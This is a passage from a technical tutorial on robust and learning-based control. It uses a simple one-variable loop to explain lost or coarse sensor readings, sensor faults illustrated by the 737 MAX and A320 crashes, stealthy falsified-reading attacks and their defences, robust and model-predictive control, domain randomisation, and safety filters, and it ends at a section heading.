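Prediction also can't account for a disturbance that no reading has shown yet. Even with a perfect model, a five-step delay lets a disturbance grow unopposed for five steps, and the variance of the deviation is 18 times that of the disturbance. With no delay, the two variances would be equal.

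### Missing readings

Wireless links drop messages, and object detectors miss objects. Suppose each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others, and the policy with a gain of 1.2 pushes only when a reading arrives. Each push removes the deviation completely. When a reading is missing, the deviation grows by 20 percent, which multiplies its square by 1.44. The mean squared deviation therefore stays finite only if 1.44(1 − p) is below 1, which means that more than about 31 percent of the readings must arrive.

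Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that better processing can't overcome this limit. When a reading is missing, their Kalman filter skips the correction step and keeps predicting. Its variance P grows during the gap, so it gives more weight to the next reading. In the example with N = W = 1, a single gap raises K from 0.66 to 0.79. No estimator with the same information has a smaller mean squared error, yet for a one-variable plant that grows by a factor a, the average of P is unbounded whenever the probability p that a reading arrives is at or below 1 − 1/a². In their example a has size 1.25 and the threshold is 36 percent. They report that errors in simulated runs slightly below and slightly above the threshold differed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

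A filter with a fixed K generally needs a larger share of readings to arrive. If K stays at 0.66 in the one-variable loop, the threshold rises from 31 to 35 percent.

Slightly below the threshold, with p = 0.3, most stretches of operation look fine. The probability of missing 20 readings in a row is only 0.0008, but such a gap multiplies a squared deviation by about 1,470, so it contributes more to the average squared deviation than a short gap does, and a longer gap contributes more still. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold depends on the measure of performance. By the same reasoning as above, the mean absolute deviation in the one-variable loop stays finite as long as 17 percent of readings arrive. A designer who cares about rare large excursions needs far more than 31 percent of readings to arrive.

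With several variables, the threshold can also depend on what the sensor measures. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the threshold for most linear plants is still 1 − 1/a², where a is now the growth factor of the fastest-growing mode, and that the amount of noise has no effect on it. The exceptions are plants in which several modes grow equally fast and the sensor can't separate them in one reading. For example, if one variable is multiplied by 2 at each step and another by −2, and the sensor measures only their sum, readings taken an even number of steps apart all reveal the same combination of the two. The filter therefore needs a reading from an odd step and one from an even step, which raises the threshold from 75 to 94 percent.

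### Missed detections in driving

Independent losses are also the easiest case to handle. If a truck hides a pedestrian in one camera frame, it will probably hide them in the next. In the one-variable loop, let q be the probability that a missing reading is followed by another missing one. The mean squared deviation stays finite only if 1.44q is below 1, so gaps must last less than 3.3 steps on average. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the gaps are. A sensor that fails only once in 10,000 steps still exceeds it if its gaps last four steps on average.

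Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, built a design method around this kind of switching. They model only the errors of the neural network that detects other vehicles, not the network itself. In their model, the network switches at random between detecting and missing the car ahead, and adds random noise in both conditions. The system passes their stability test if some measure of the deviation, which may weight the two conditions differently, falls on average. The deviation may grow while the network misses the car ahead, as long as the periods of detection more than make up for that growth.

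Yan and colleagues use the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. During a missed detection, the system loses the distance but keeps a rough estimate of the relative speed. Their method therefore produced two sets of gains. The policy reacts to both distance and speed while the car ahead is visible, and only to speed, with a higher gain, while it isn't. They compared this policy in simulation with three common driving policies, over 500 runs per method. When misses began every 2 seconds on average and lasted a quarter of a second, all four policies kept the car under control, although two became much less accurate when the car ahead kept changing speed. When misses began every third of a second, so that the car ahead was undetected 43 percent of the time, only the new method kept the loop stable. With the other three, the distance didn't stabilise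 and some runs ended in simulated collisions.

The comparison favours the new method, because its designers gave it the detector's error rates. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates would change with weather, traffic and light, and that their paper leaves out bias. A companion paper from the same group, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds a bounded bias of unknown size. Neither the bias nor the noise appears in the stability condition. As in the one-variable loop, they determine how far off the car ends up, while the pattern of missed detections can determine whether it stays under control.

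### How many bits a loop needs

Readings can also be too coarse. Suppose the readings place the deviation within an interval, and the plant stretches that interval by a factor of 1.2 each step. A reading of R bits can single out one of 2^R parts of the interval, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is above 1.2, which requires R to be above log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step. A yes-or-no reading halves the interval, so one every three steps is enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time, but one every four steps is too few, because it grows by a factor of 2.07.

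This is the *data-rate theorem*. For a linear plant with several growing modes, the required rate is the sum of the log₂ of each mode's growth factor. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) credits this result to Nair and Evans. The requirement holds for every way of encoding the readings and every policy.

Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, connected the data-rate limit with the arrival threshold. When the number of bits per message, R, varies randomly from step to step, the one-variable loop can be stabilised in the mean-square sense only if 1.44 times the average of 2^(−2R) is below 1. A lost message has R = 0, and a message that carries an exact number has infinite R. If every message is one or the other, the formula gives the same 31 percent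 threshold as before. If each message that arrives carries a single bit, the threshold is 41 percent.

Real sensors send far more than a quarter of a bit per step, so the theorem rarely limits a design directly. It does show that stability requires little precision compared with timeliness. The theorem also assumes a known plant. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that an uncertain plant needs a higher rate, and *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (2015) finds that, for plants with one variable, no rate meets its conditions once uncertainty passes a certain level. Nonlinear machines have no such simple figure. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which simulates a walking machine, computes a similar growth rate but warns that this rate is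 not automatically the threshold, and that a machine can stay predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

### One sensor, two sensors: the 737 MAX

The standard defence against bias is a second sensor. If the two readings disagree, the system can detect that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. With three sensors, it can take the middle reading, which stays between the two good ones no matter how wrong the third is.

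The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, shows what can happen without such a comparison. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two vanes that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when that angle became too large, but it used only one of the two vanes on any given flight. Mechanics had replaced the left vane the day before the crash. According to the October 2019 final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

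MCAS was a short, fixed rule written by engineers, not a learned system, and it did what they had designed it to do with the reading it received. A better model of the aircraft would have made no difference, but the reading from the other vane, which was available on board, would have. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. Before the aircraft returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to make MCAS compare both vanes, shut off if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees, and activate only once for each episode of high angle.

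### Faults that sensors share

A third sensor helps only if the sensors fail separately. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together on about 3 flights in a million. If 1 percent of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a software error, all three fail together on 10 flights in a million.

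In November 2008 an Airbus A320 with three angle-of-attack vanes crashed near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The French investigation bureau, BEA, found that water had entered two of the vanes when workers rinsed the aircraft, and had frozen during the flight. Both vanes stuck at nearly the same angle, so their wrong readings agreed. The automatic stall protection, which the crew were testing at low altitude, did not engage.

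Learned perception makes shared faults more likely. Two cameras that feed copies of the same neural network will tend to miss the same unusual object, and different networks trained on the same data may also miss the same objects. When modules share an input, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as with the wrong calibration values in the quadrotor study. Radar is a better check on a camera than a second camera is, because fog and glare affect radar and cameras differently.

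The model can also help check the sensor. The system predicts each reading from the last one and raises an alarm if the difference, reading minus prediction, is too large. In the one-variable loop, a sudden bias of d produces a difference of d at that step, which is easy to detect if d is well above the noise, and only −0.2d at each step afterward. A slowly growing bias never produces the initial jump. It produces only a small steady difference, which is hard to distinguish from noise and, even when detected, could come from either the sensor or a real push.

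### Falsified readings

An attacker who can alter the readings can do worse than any natural fault, because the attacker can choose errors that the model expects. Suppose someone adds 0.01 to the first reading of the one-variable loop, 0.012 to the second, and so on, always 20 percent more than before. A false deviation that grows by 20 percent per step is exactly what the model predicts for a real one. The policy with a gain of 1.2 responds to the first false reading by pushing the plant to −0.012. From then on, the true deviation and the falsification cancel in every reading:

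| Step | Added to the reading | Reading | True deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 50 | 91 | 0 | −91 |

The difference between predicted and actual readings is 0.01 at the first step and zero at every later step, so no alarm based on this sensor and this model can detect the attack after the first step. The plant's instability causes the damage while the policy receives readings of zero and takes no action. On a plant that returns to rest by itself, a falsification that followed the model in the same way would decay, and the attacker would have to keep adding errors that the model doesn't predict.

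Protection requires a reading that the attacker can't alter. With three sensors, the middle reading is safe if the attacker controls one of them, and in general the uncompromised sensors must outnumber the falsified ones. Encrypting the messages protects the connection but not the sensor, because a false satellite-navigation signal or a doctored road sign produces a wrong reading before there is any message to encrypt.

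## Designing policies for a bounded model error

Even with perfect sensors, the designer of the one-variable loop doesn't know the true b. But if the designer can bound the model's error, they can look for a policy that works for every plant within that bound. Engineers call this range of possible plants the *uncertainty set* and the approach *robust control*.

Suppose b may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2. A gain of 1.2, which is ideal when b is 1, makes the loop diverge when b is 2. A gain of 0.96 multiplies the deviation by 0.72 at b = 0.5 and by −0.72 at b = 2, so at most 72 percent of a deviation remains after each step. Any other constant gain does worse at one end of the range. However, the lower gain corrects more slowly when the model is right. At b = 1, it takes four steps to remove 99 percent of a deviation, instead of one.

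| Possible values of b | Best constant gain | Most that is left after one step | Left after one step if b is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.2 | 12% | 0% |
| 0.7 to 1.4 | 1.14 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.96 | 72% | 24% |
| 0.3 to 3 | 0.73 | 98% | 47% |

No constant gain k works if the largest possible b is 11 or more times the smallest, because bk must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. A policy that estimates b while it runs can handle a wider range.

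The guarantee does not hold if the true plant lies outside the set. With k = 0.96, the loop is stable for any b from 0.21 to 2.29. If the plant also has a one-step delay that the designer left out, the upper limit falls to 1.04. At b = 2, which the design was supposed to cover, the deviation then oscillates and grows by about 39 percent per step.

### Integral action

Under a steady push of 0.1 per step, the proportional policy with k = 0.96 settles at a deviation of 0.36 if b is 0.5, 0.13 if b is 1, and 0.06 if b is 2.

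*Integral action* removes this deviation even when b is unknown. The policy keeps a running sum of all deviations and adds, say, −0.1 times that sum to its action. While any deviation remains, the sum keeps changing and so does the action. The loop therefore settles at zero deviation for every b at which it is stable.

The extra term reduces the margin, lowering the upper limit on b from 2.29 to 2.18. It also slows the correction, so at b = 1 the last part of the deviation shrinks by only about 14 percent per step. Integral action works only against constant disturbances. If the hill keeps getting steeper and the push grows by 0.01 every step, the loop settles at a deviation of 0.1 when b is 1. Integral action also can't correct a biased sensor, as the previous section showed.

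When the actuator reaches its limit, the deviation persists and the sum keeps growing, so the policy keeps pushing the plant in the same direction long after it has passed the target. Designers prevent this *windup* by stopping the summation while the actuator is at its limit.

### H-infinity design

Integral action corrects for constant disturbances, but a model can be wrong about fast motions and right about slow ones. *H-infinity design* lets the designer set a separate error bound for each frequency. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear loop is the largest factor by which it can magnify a sine wave of any frequency, and the method looks for the policy that minimizes this factor.

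The designer first chooses a weight W, the largest relative model error expected at each frequency. W is typically small for slow motions and above 1 (an error of over 100 percent) for fast ones, where hardware bends or lags. The designer then looks for a policy that keeps W times the size of T, the complementary sensitivity function, below 1 at every frequency. By the small-gain theorem, such a policy stabilises every plant whose error stays within W and that has as many unstable modes as the model. In 1989 Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis showed how to compute these policies by solving two matrix equations, and standard engineering software now does this.

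In the one-variable loop, the designer can set the model's b to 1.25, the middle of the range from 0.5 to 2, so that the relative error is at most 60 percent. No linear policy can get the peak of T below 1.2 for this plant, and the constant gain of 0.96 achieves 1.2, so the method arrives at the same policy as before. But the guarantee is now broader, because the loop, like the original design with k = 1.2, tolerates any relative error up to 83 percent, even if the actuator's strength differs between slow and fast motions. An ignored delay of one step is still outside the set, because it amounts to an error of 200 percent at the highest frequency.

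### Tubes around a plan

A stable controller can still drive a robot arm into a wall. *Model-predictive control* (MPC) accounts for such limits when it plans. At each step, it uses the model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again. The best plan often runs right up to a limit, so even a tiny disturbance can push the system past it.

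*Tube MPC* keeps the plan a safe distance from the limit. It combines a planned action v, based on the model without disturbances, with feedback on the difference between the actual state x and the planned state z:

u = v − k(x − z).

Let b be 1, k be 0.6, and disturbances be at most 0.1 per step. Each step multiplies the difference by 0.6 and adds at most 0.1. If the difference is at most 0.25 now, it will be at most 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25 at the next step, so it never leaves that range. This range around the plan is called the *tube*. If x must stay below 1, the planner must keep the planned x below 0.75. The feedback can add up to 0.15 to the planned push, so the planner must also leave that much of the actuator's strength unused.

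An error in b adds a disturbance of size (b − 1)v, which grows with the planned action v. If b may be off by 10 percent and planned actions go up to 0.5, the half-width of the tube rises from 0.25 to 0.44, so the planner must use a limit of 0.56. If b may be off by 50 percent, the half-width rises to 3.5, which exceeds the limit, so the planner finds no acceptable plan even when the model is exactly right. A gain of 1.2 would reduce the half-width to 0.875, leaving a planning limit of 0.125.

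A single error bound for all states works poorly for learned models, since they are accurate near their training data and can be far off elsewhere. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) let the bound grow with distance from the data. To bound the error at a new point, they add the model's error on each training example to L times the distance between that example and the new point, where L is an upper limit on how quickly the error can change with distance. The smallest of these sums is the bound.

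The tube's width then affects the error bound used to compute it, because a larger deviation takes the plant further from the data, where the model may be worse. Suppose the plan in the one-variable loop stays on the training data, where the error is at most 0.02, and the error depends only on the state. Each step now multiplies the deviation by up to 0.6 + L. With L = 0.3, the half-width is 0.2, compared with 0.05 if the error were the same everywhere. If L is 0.4 or more, there is no finite tube.

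Chou and colleagues' planner builds a path piece by piece and rejects any piece whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the region around the data. They tested it on a car, a quadrotor and a task with a deformable object that has 22 state variables. Planners that ignored the tube or the trusted region sometimes lost stability or entered unsafe states. Because the true L is unknown, the method estimates it from samples, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

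### Robust Markov decision processes

Many decision problems have a list of separate states instead of a continuous deviation. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the reward for each step, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. The value V(s) of a state is the expected total reward from there under the best policy, and it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

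V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. In a *robust MDP*, the probabilities may be anywhere in an uncertainty set. As *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, the robust return of a policy is its expected return under the worst probabilities in the set. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

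Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.8, and otherwise to a worthless state. Another action always leads to a state worth 7. Under the ordinary equation, the first action is better because its expected value is 8. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the first action's expected value is 6 in the worst case, so the second action is better under the robust equation.

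A computer can solve the robust equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the error by at most γ each time. This works only if the set is *rectangular*, which means that the worst probabilities for one state and action don't depend on the choice for any other. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular sets have no equation that shrinks the error this way. Without assumptions about the set, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be computationally intractable, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), and the best policy may need to depend on past states and actions.

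Rectangular sets are convenient, but they can make a policy far too pessimistic. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give a small MDP as an example. From the starting state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The second action leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. Both states lead back to the start. If p is completely unknown, choosing by coin toss still reaches the good state half the time, because any change in p that hurts one action helps the other equally. A set that is rectangular over states and actions does not preserve this link. It allows p = 0 for the first action together with p = 1 for the second, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

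A weaker form of rectangularity keeps the link between actions in the same state, so the coin toss still helps, but it doesn't link different states. A robot on a floor of unknown friction faces roughly the same friction everywhere, whereas the rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery in exactly the states where that does the most harm. If p in the example is known to be either 0 or 1, memory helps even more than a coin toss, because the policy can try the first action once and then keep using whichever action leads to the good state.

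### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* trains a single policy to do well on average, rather than in the worst case, across many simulated versions of the plant. Before each training run, the program draws new values for uncertain quantities such as mass, friction or delay. The method needs a simulator with adjustable parameters but no equations for the plant, which is largely why it is so common in robotics.

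If training draws b uniformly from 0.5 to 2 in the one-variable loop, a gain of 0.86 gives the smallest mean squared deviation after one step. At b = 0.5, this gain leaves 77 percent of a deviation, compared with 72 percent for the worst-case gain of 0.96, but its mean squared deviation over the whole range is about 11 percent lower. An average can hide failures in rare cases, particularly because training runs are short and may end before a slowly growing deviation adds much to the average.

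*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares worst-case design and domain randomisation with certainty equivalence for linear plants whose model comes from data. Worst-case design can stabilise the plant with a coarser model, so it needs less data to do so, but its guaranteed performance improves more slowly as data accumulate. Domain randomisation with a suitable distribution eventually improves as fast as certainty equivalence, at the best possible rate.

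A racing experiment in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) tested how randomised training affects a planner whose model stays wrong. The researchers trained an MPC policy in a simulator with randomly varied friction and puddles, while the planner's own model contained neither. On a course with puddles, the ordinary MPC spun out in all four trials, and the trained one completed all four. The trained MPC covered the 100-metre stretch with the puddles in 6 seconds and never slid sideways by more than 3.2 degrees. On the passes it completed, the ordinary MPC averaged 8 seconds and a peak slide of 29 degrees. The two were equally fast on the dry approach, so in this case the added robustness did not make the car slower.

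Training changed the planner's objective. The weights on following the reference turning rate and sideways slip were on average about 100 times higher than in the ordinary MPC. The difference in sliding is large, although there were only four trials.

Training on a wider range of conditions isn't reliably better. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three common learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with five widths of randomisation, from none to extensive. They then tested the policies near the nominal conditions and under shifted ones. All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage. The benefit depended on the task, the algorithm, the width and the test conditions. Wide randomisation did not consistently beat narrow, even though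 the two widest settings covered all the shifted test conditions.

One reason is that a policy without information about the current conditions has to compromise among all the conditions it might face, as the constant gain does in the one-variable loop. Pessimism can also prevent useful actions. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) studies a planner that pushes a T-shaped block and scores each candidate plan on many randomised models. In its preliminary results, scoring plans by their good outcomes sometimes worked better than scoring them by their bad ones, because it favoured plans that touched the block. The planner can't move the block without contact, even though contact makes the outcome uncertain.

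Randomisation sometimes helps with errors that training never included. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained language-model agents that call software tools on perturbed tasks. Training had contained no runtime errors, yet the performance drop they caused was 8.4 percentage points (about 27 percent) smaller than for an agent trained on clean tasks. In tests with temporary errors, failures where the agent omitted a necessary call fell from about 380 to 240, while failures from wrong calls rose from about 430 to 460. The agents had apparently learned to keep trying, which helps with temporary errors but does not make the calls more accurate. Training on perturbed tasks made no difference when the agent had to choose between tools with the same name.

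### A stabilising loop inside the learned policy

A designer can also use a rough model to build a simple feedback controller and have a learned policy choose only its targets. Many robot arms work this way. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) shows that this controller also makes learning easier.

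A learning program improves its policy by estimating how a small change in the policy would change the result. Suppose the policy for the one-variable loop is a fixed list of pushes. When b is 1, increasing the first push by 1 changes the state at step 20 by about 32. If b is really 0.9, the change is about 29, so the estimate is off by 3. With an inner loop of gain 0.6, the learned part instead sets a target for each step. Changing the first target then has almost no effect on the state at step 20, and an error in b hardly affects the estimate.

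Westenbroek and colleagues prove a general version. They record real runs and use the model only to estimate the effects of small changes. Let Δ be the largest error in the model's estimate of these effects for one step, and T the number of steps. The bound on the error of the whole estimate can grow exponentially with T without a stabilising inner loop, but is proportional to TΔ with one. The theorem assumes that the inner loop stabilises the real plant as well as the model, and they leave open how large a mismatch between the two this allows.

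In tests on a small racing car, the model ignored drag, motor delays and a steering bias. The inner controller alone followed a figure-eight path inaccurately, and the method clearly improved the tracking with 2.2 minutes of driving data. It also worked on a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, using 5.9 minutes of data and a model that treated the robot as a point with a position and a heading. In a simulator of the car, the method learned faster than four standard algorithms that used the same inner controller, although those had to learn the car's dynamics from scratch. For tasks with a lot of contact, such as handling objects, it is often unclear how to design a suitable inner controller.

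### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

A designer can cap the learned policy's Lipschitz constant without any model of the plant. This limits how much the policy's action can change per unit of change in the reading. In the one-variable loop, it is a cap on the gain. A cap of 1 rules out overcorrection for any b below 2.2, but it doesn't help if the actuator is too weak. A cap below 0.2 makes the loop impossible to stabilise when b is 1.

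*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) analyses policies that imitate an expert with their gain capped at α. If readings can be wrong by up to ζ and the policy's actions differ from the expert's by up to ε, the paper's stability guarantee requires αζ + ε to stay below a threshold that depends on the plant and the task. Lowering α reduces αζ, but once α is below the expert's own gain, the policy can no longer copy the expert and ε rises.

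In the vehicle simulation, the expert has a gain of 0.51. A policy with its gain capped at 1 copies the expert exactly and follows a path just as well, but it gets worse when the readings are disturbed. Lowering the cap to 0.1 makes the policy follow the path poorly even with undisturbed readings, though disturbing them barely makes it any worse. The experiment changed only the readings, so it gives no evidence about a wrong model of the vehicle. The low cap was also relatively harmless because the vehicle doesn't move away from its path exponentially when left alone.

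### Policies that are stable by construction

Capping the whole policy restricts it more than necessary, because a strong reaction is dangerous only if it feeds back on itself. The Youla parameterisation, known since the 1970s, describes every stabilising policy for a linear plant in a form that avoids this danger. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to nonlinear plants and learned policies.

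The method starts with a base controller that already stabilises the plant and a state estimator that predicts each reading. A neural network receives only the surprise, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and adds a correction to the base controller's action. In the one-variable loop, the prediction is 1.2x + u. If b is exactly 1, the surprise equals the outside disturbance whatever the network does. The network's output therefore never returns to its input, so a network that is stable on its own can't destabilise the loop.

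Barbara and colleagues use a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), a kind of neural network with memory. A REN is stable for every setting of its weights, so training cannot produce an unstable policy if the model is right. The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements. Two runs under the same disturbance may never converge, but the difference between them stays within a bound set by the size of the disturbance.

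Model error restores the feedback from the network's output to its input. If the model assumes b is 1 but it is actually 1.1, a tenth of every action shows up in the next surprise. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability only if the network's gain stays below a limit. With a base controller of gain 0.6, that limit is 7 if b may be off by 10 percent and 1 if it may be off by 50 percent. A larger uncertainty set therefore reduces how much the network can improve control.

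The researchers tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. They used domain randomisation, training two policies on random masses from that range. The Youla-REN policy had a limit on its network's gain, and the second policy's network received the raw readings and had no limit. Both did well over most of the range. In runs longer than those used for training, however, the second policy became unstable at small masses, while the Youla-REN policy stayed stable and close to the best achievable performance across the range. Both had trained on small masses, but the training runs were too short to show the slow divergence.

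A policy that reacts to surprises also needs less restriction than one that reacts to readings. When the researchers gave a REN the raw readings and limited its gain enough to guarantee stability, performance dropped sharply, because the network's actions affect the readings much more than they affect the surprises.

Another test used Doyle's plant with an exact model. Policies with an unrestricted connection to the readings looked stable over the 100 seconds used for training but diverged in longer runs. The Youla-REN policies stayed stable, and their performance approached that of the optimal LQG policy. But the optimal policy has almost no stability margin on this plant, so the test doesn't show how the learned policies would cope with a slightly stronger actuator. For the cart, the researchers had to bound the effect of the uncertain pole mass explicitly and adjust the base controller's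 estimator until it was stable for every mass in the range.

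## Safety filters and fallback controllers

Unlike the design methods in the previous section, a *safety filter* does not require access to the policy or its training. It sits between a finished policy and the plant, checks each proposed action, and makes the smallest possible change to any action that could break a limit. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a typical filter has a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes effect.

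A working filter keeps the system safe even if the policy is bad, so filters are attractive for learned policies that nobody can analyse. But most filters use a model of the plant to predict an action's effect, and that model can be wrong too.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how much room is left before a limit. It is positive inside the permitted region, zero at the edge and negative outside. If x must stay below 1 in the one-variable loop, a natural choice is h(x) = 1 − x. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a discrete-time condition for permitted actions, which in its simplest form is

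h(x(t+1)) − h(x(t)) ≥ −c h(x(t)),

where c is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most the share c of the remaining room, so a plant that starts inside the limit never crosses it. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Let c be 0.5 and x be 0.9. The remaining room is 0.1, so the next state may be at most 0.95. Without any action it would be 1.08, so a filter designed for b = 1 requires u to be −0.13 or lower. It leaves a proposal of −0.5 unchanged and replaces a proposal of 0 with −0.13.

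If b is really 0.5, the push of −0.13 has half the expected effect and the next state is 1.015, which is over the limit. A *robust* barrier applies the condition to every plant in the uncertainty set. If b can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, u must be −0.26 or lower. With u at −0.26, the next state is 0.95 if b is 0.5 and 0.82 if b is 1.

The difference grows over many steps. Suppose the policy is so bad that it always proposes a huge push toward the limit, and only the filter holds it back. The table shows where x settles:

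| True b | Filter designed for b = 1 | Filter designed for b from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 1.11 |

The robust filter keeps x within the limit for every b in its set, but when the model is right, it needlessly keeps x a sixth short of the limit. At b = 0.4, just outside the set, it fails too. Even where a filter works, x stays near the limit and never returns to zero, so the loop is safe but does nothing useful.

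### States that are already lost

So far we have assumed that the actuator can push as hard as the filter requires. With pushes of at most 0.1 and b at 1, the plant can recover only from deviations up to 0.5, by the same calculation as for the limited actuator in the section on stability. From x = 0.6, the deviation grows past 1 on the ninth step, whatever the policy does. The barrier should therefore be 0.5 − x, although the limit is still 1.

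Engineers can find this boundary by working backward from the limit. If x is above 0.917, even the strongest push leaves it above 1 after one step. If x is above 0.847, the same push leaves it above 0.917, so the plant crosses the limit one step later. Repeating the calculation moves the boundary down to 0.5. Schoellig and colleagues describe the general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which usually works on a grid of states. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with six variables needs a trillion points.

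*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) approximates the boundary between safe and unsafe states for a simulated racing car with six state variables. A state is labelled safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds on a learned model, avoids a collision. A neural network trained on these labels serves as the barrier. Of the sampled states outside the obstacle, 2.6 percent were unsafe by this test. The share was 0.34 percent at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.37 percent above 4 m/s. A barrier that measures only the distance to the obstacle would treat all of these states as safe.

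### Predictive safety filters

Before applying each action the policy proposes, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan that starts with that action, respects all limits and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe. If such a plan exists, the filter applies the action. Otherwise it searches for the closest action that has such a plan. This method avoids computing the whole safe region in advance.

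In the one-variable loop with pushes of at most 0.1, the rule u = −x keeps any deviation up to 0.1 safe, so those deviations can form the final region. If the policy proposes a push of 0.1 at x = 0.3, x would move to 0.46, and pushing back at full strength would take 13 steps to reach the final region. A filter that plans only ten steps of recovery cuts the push to 0.075, although the full push would have been safe. If the true b were 0.5, the plan would fail, because the plant could recover only from deviations up to 0.25. Robust filters tighten the limits in the plan to allow for such errors, much like the tubes in the previous section.

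A safety filter can act on a robot's foot placement instead of its motor commands. *Shield-Loco* (2026) simulates a learned walking policy a few steps ahead and, if it predicts a violation, searches for other footholds. The learned policy still moves the joints.

When the filter finds no acceptable plan, the system in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) follows the last plan that worked, with feedback corrections. The plans in the paper's experiments cover only 9 to 15 steps. If the stored plan runs out before the filter finds a new one, the system applies the policy's unfiltered action.

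The way a filter tests for recovery strongly affects how often it interferes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that all use a fixed backup policy. In the main example, a simulated robot has to pass through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall.

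| Filter | How it tests for recovery | Steps with the policy's own action | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | Could the backup policy take over now? | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | Could it take over after one more step? | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | Could it take over at any time in the next 10 s? | 87.5% | yes |

With either of the stricter filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket, so it was safe but made no progress. Gatekeeper let the robot leave the pocket once it had time to reach the next safe place. The results are averages over five simulated trials. Kim and colleagues caution that all three filters depend on the quality of the backup policy and the accuracy of the model.

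### The Simplex architecture

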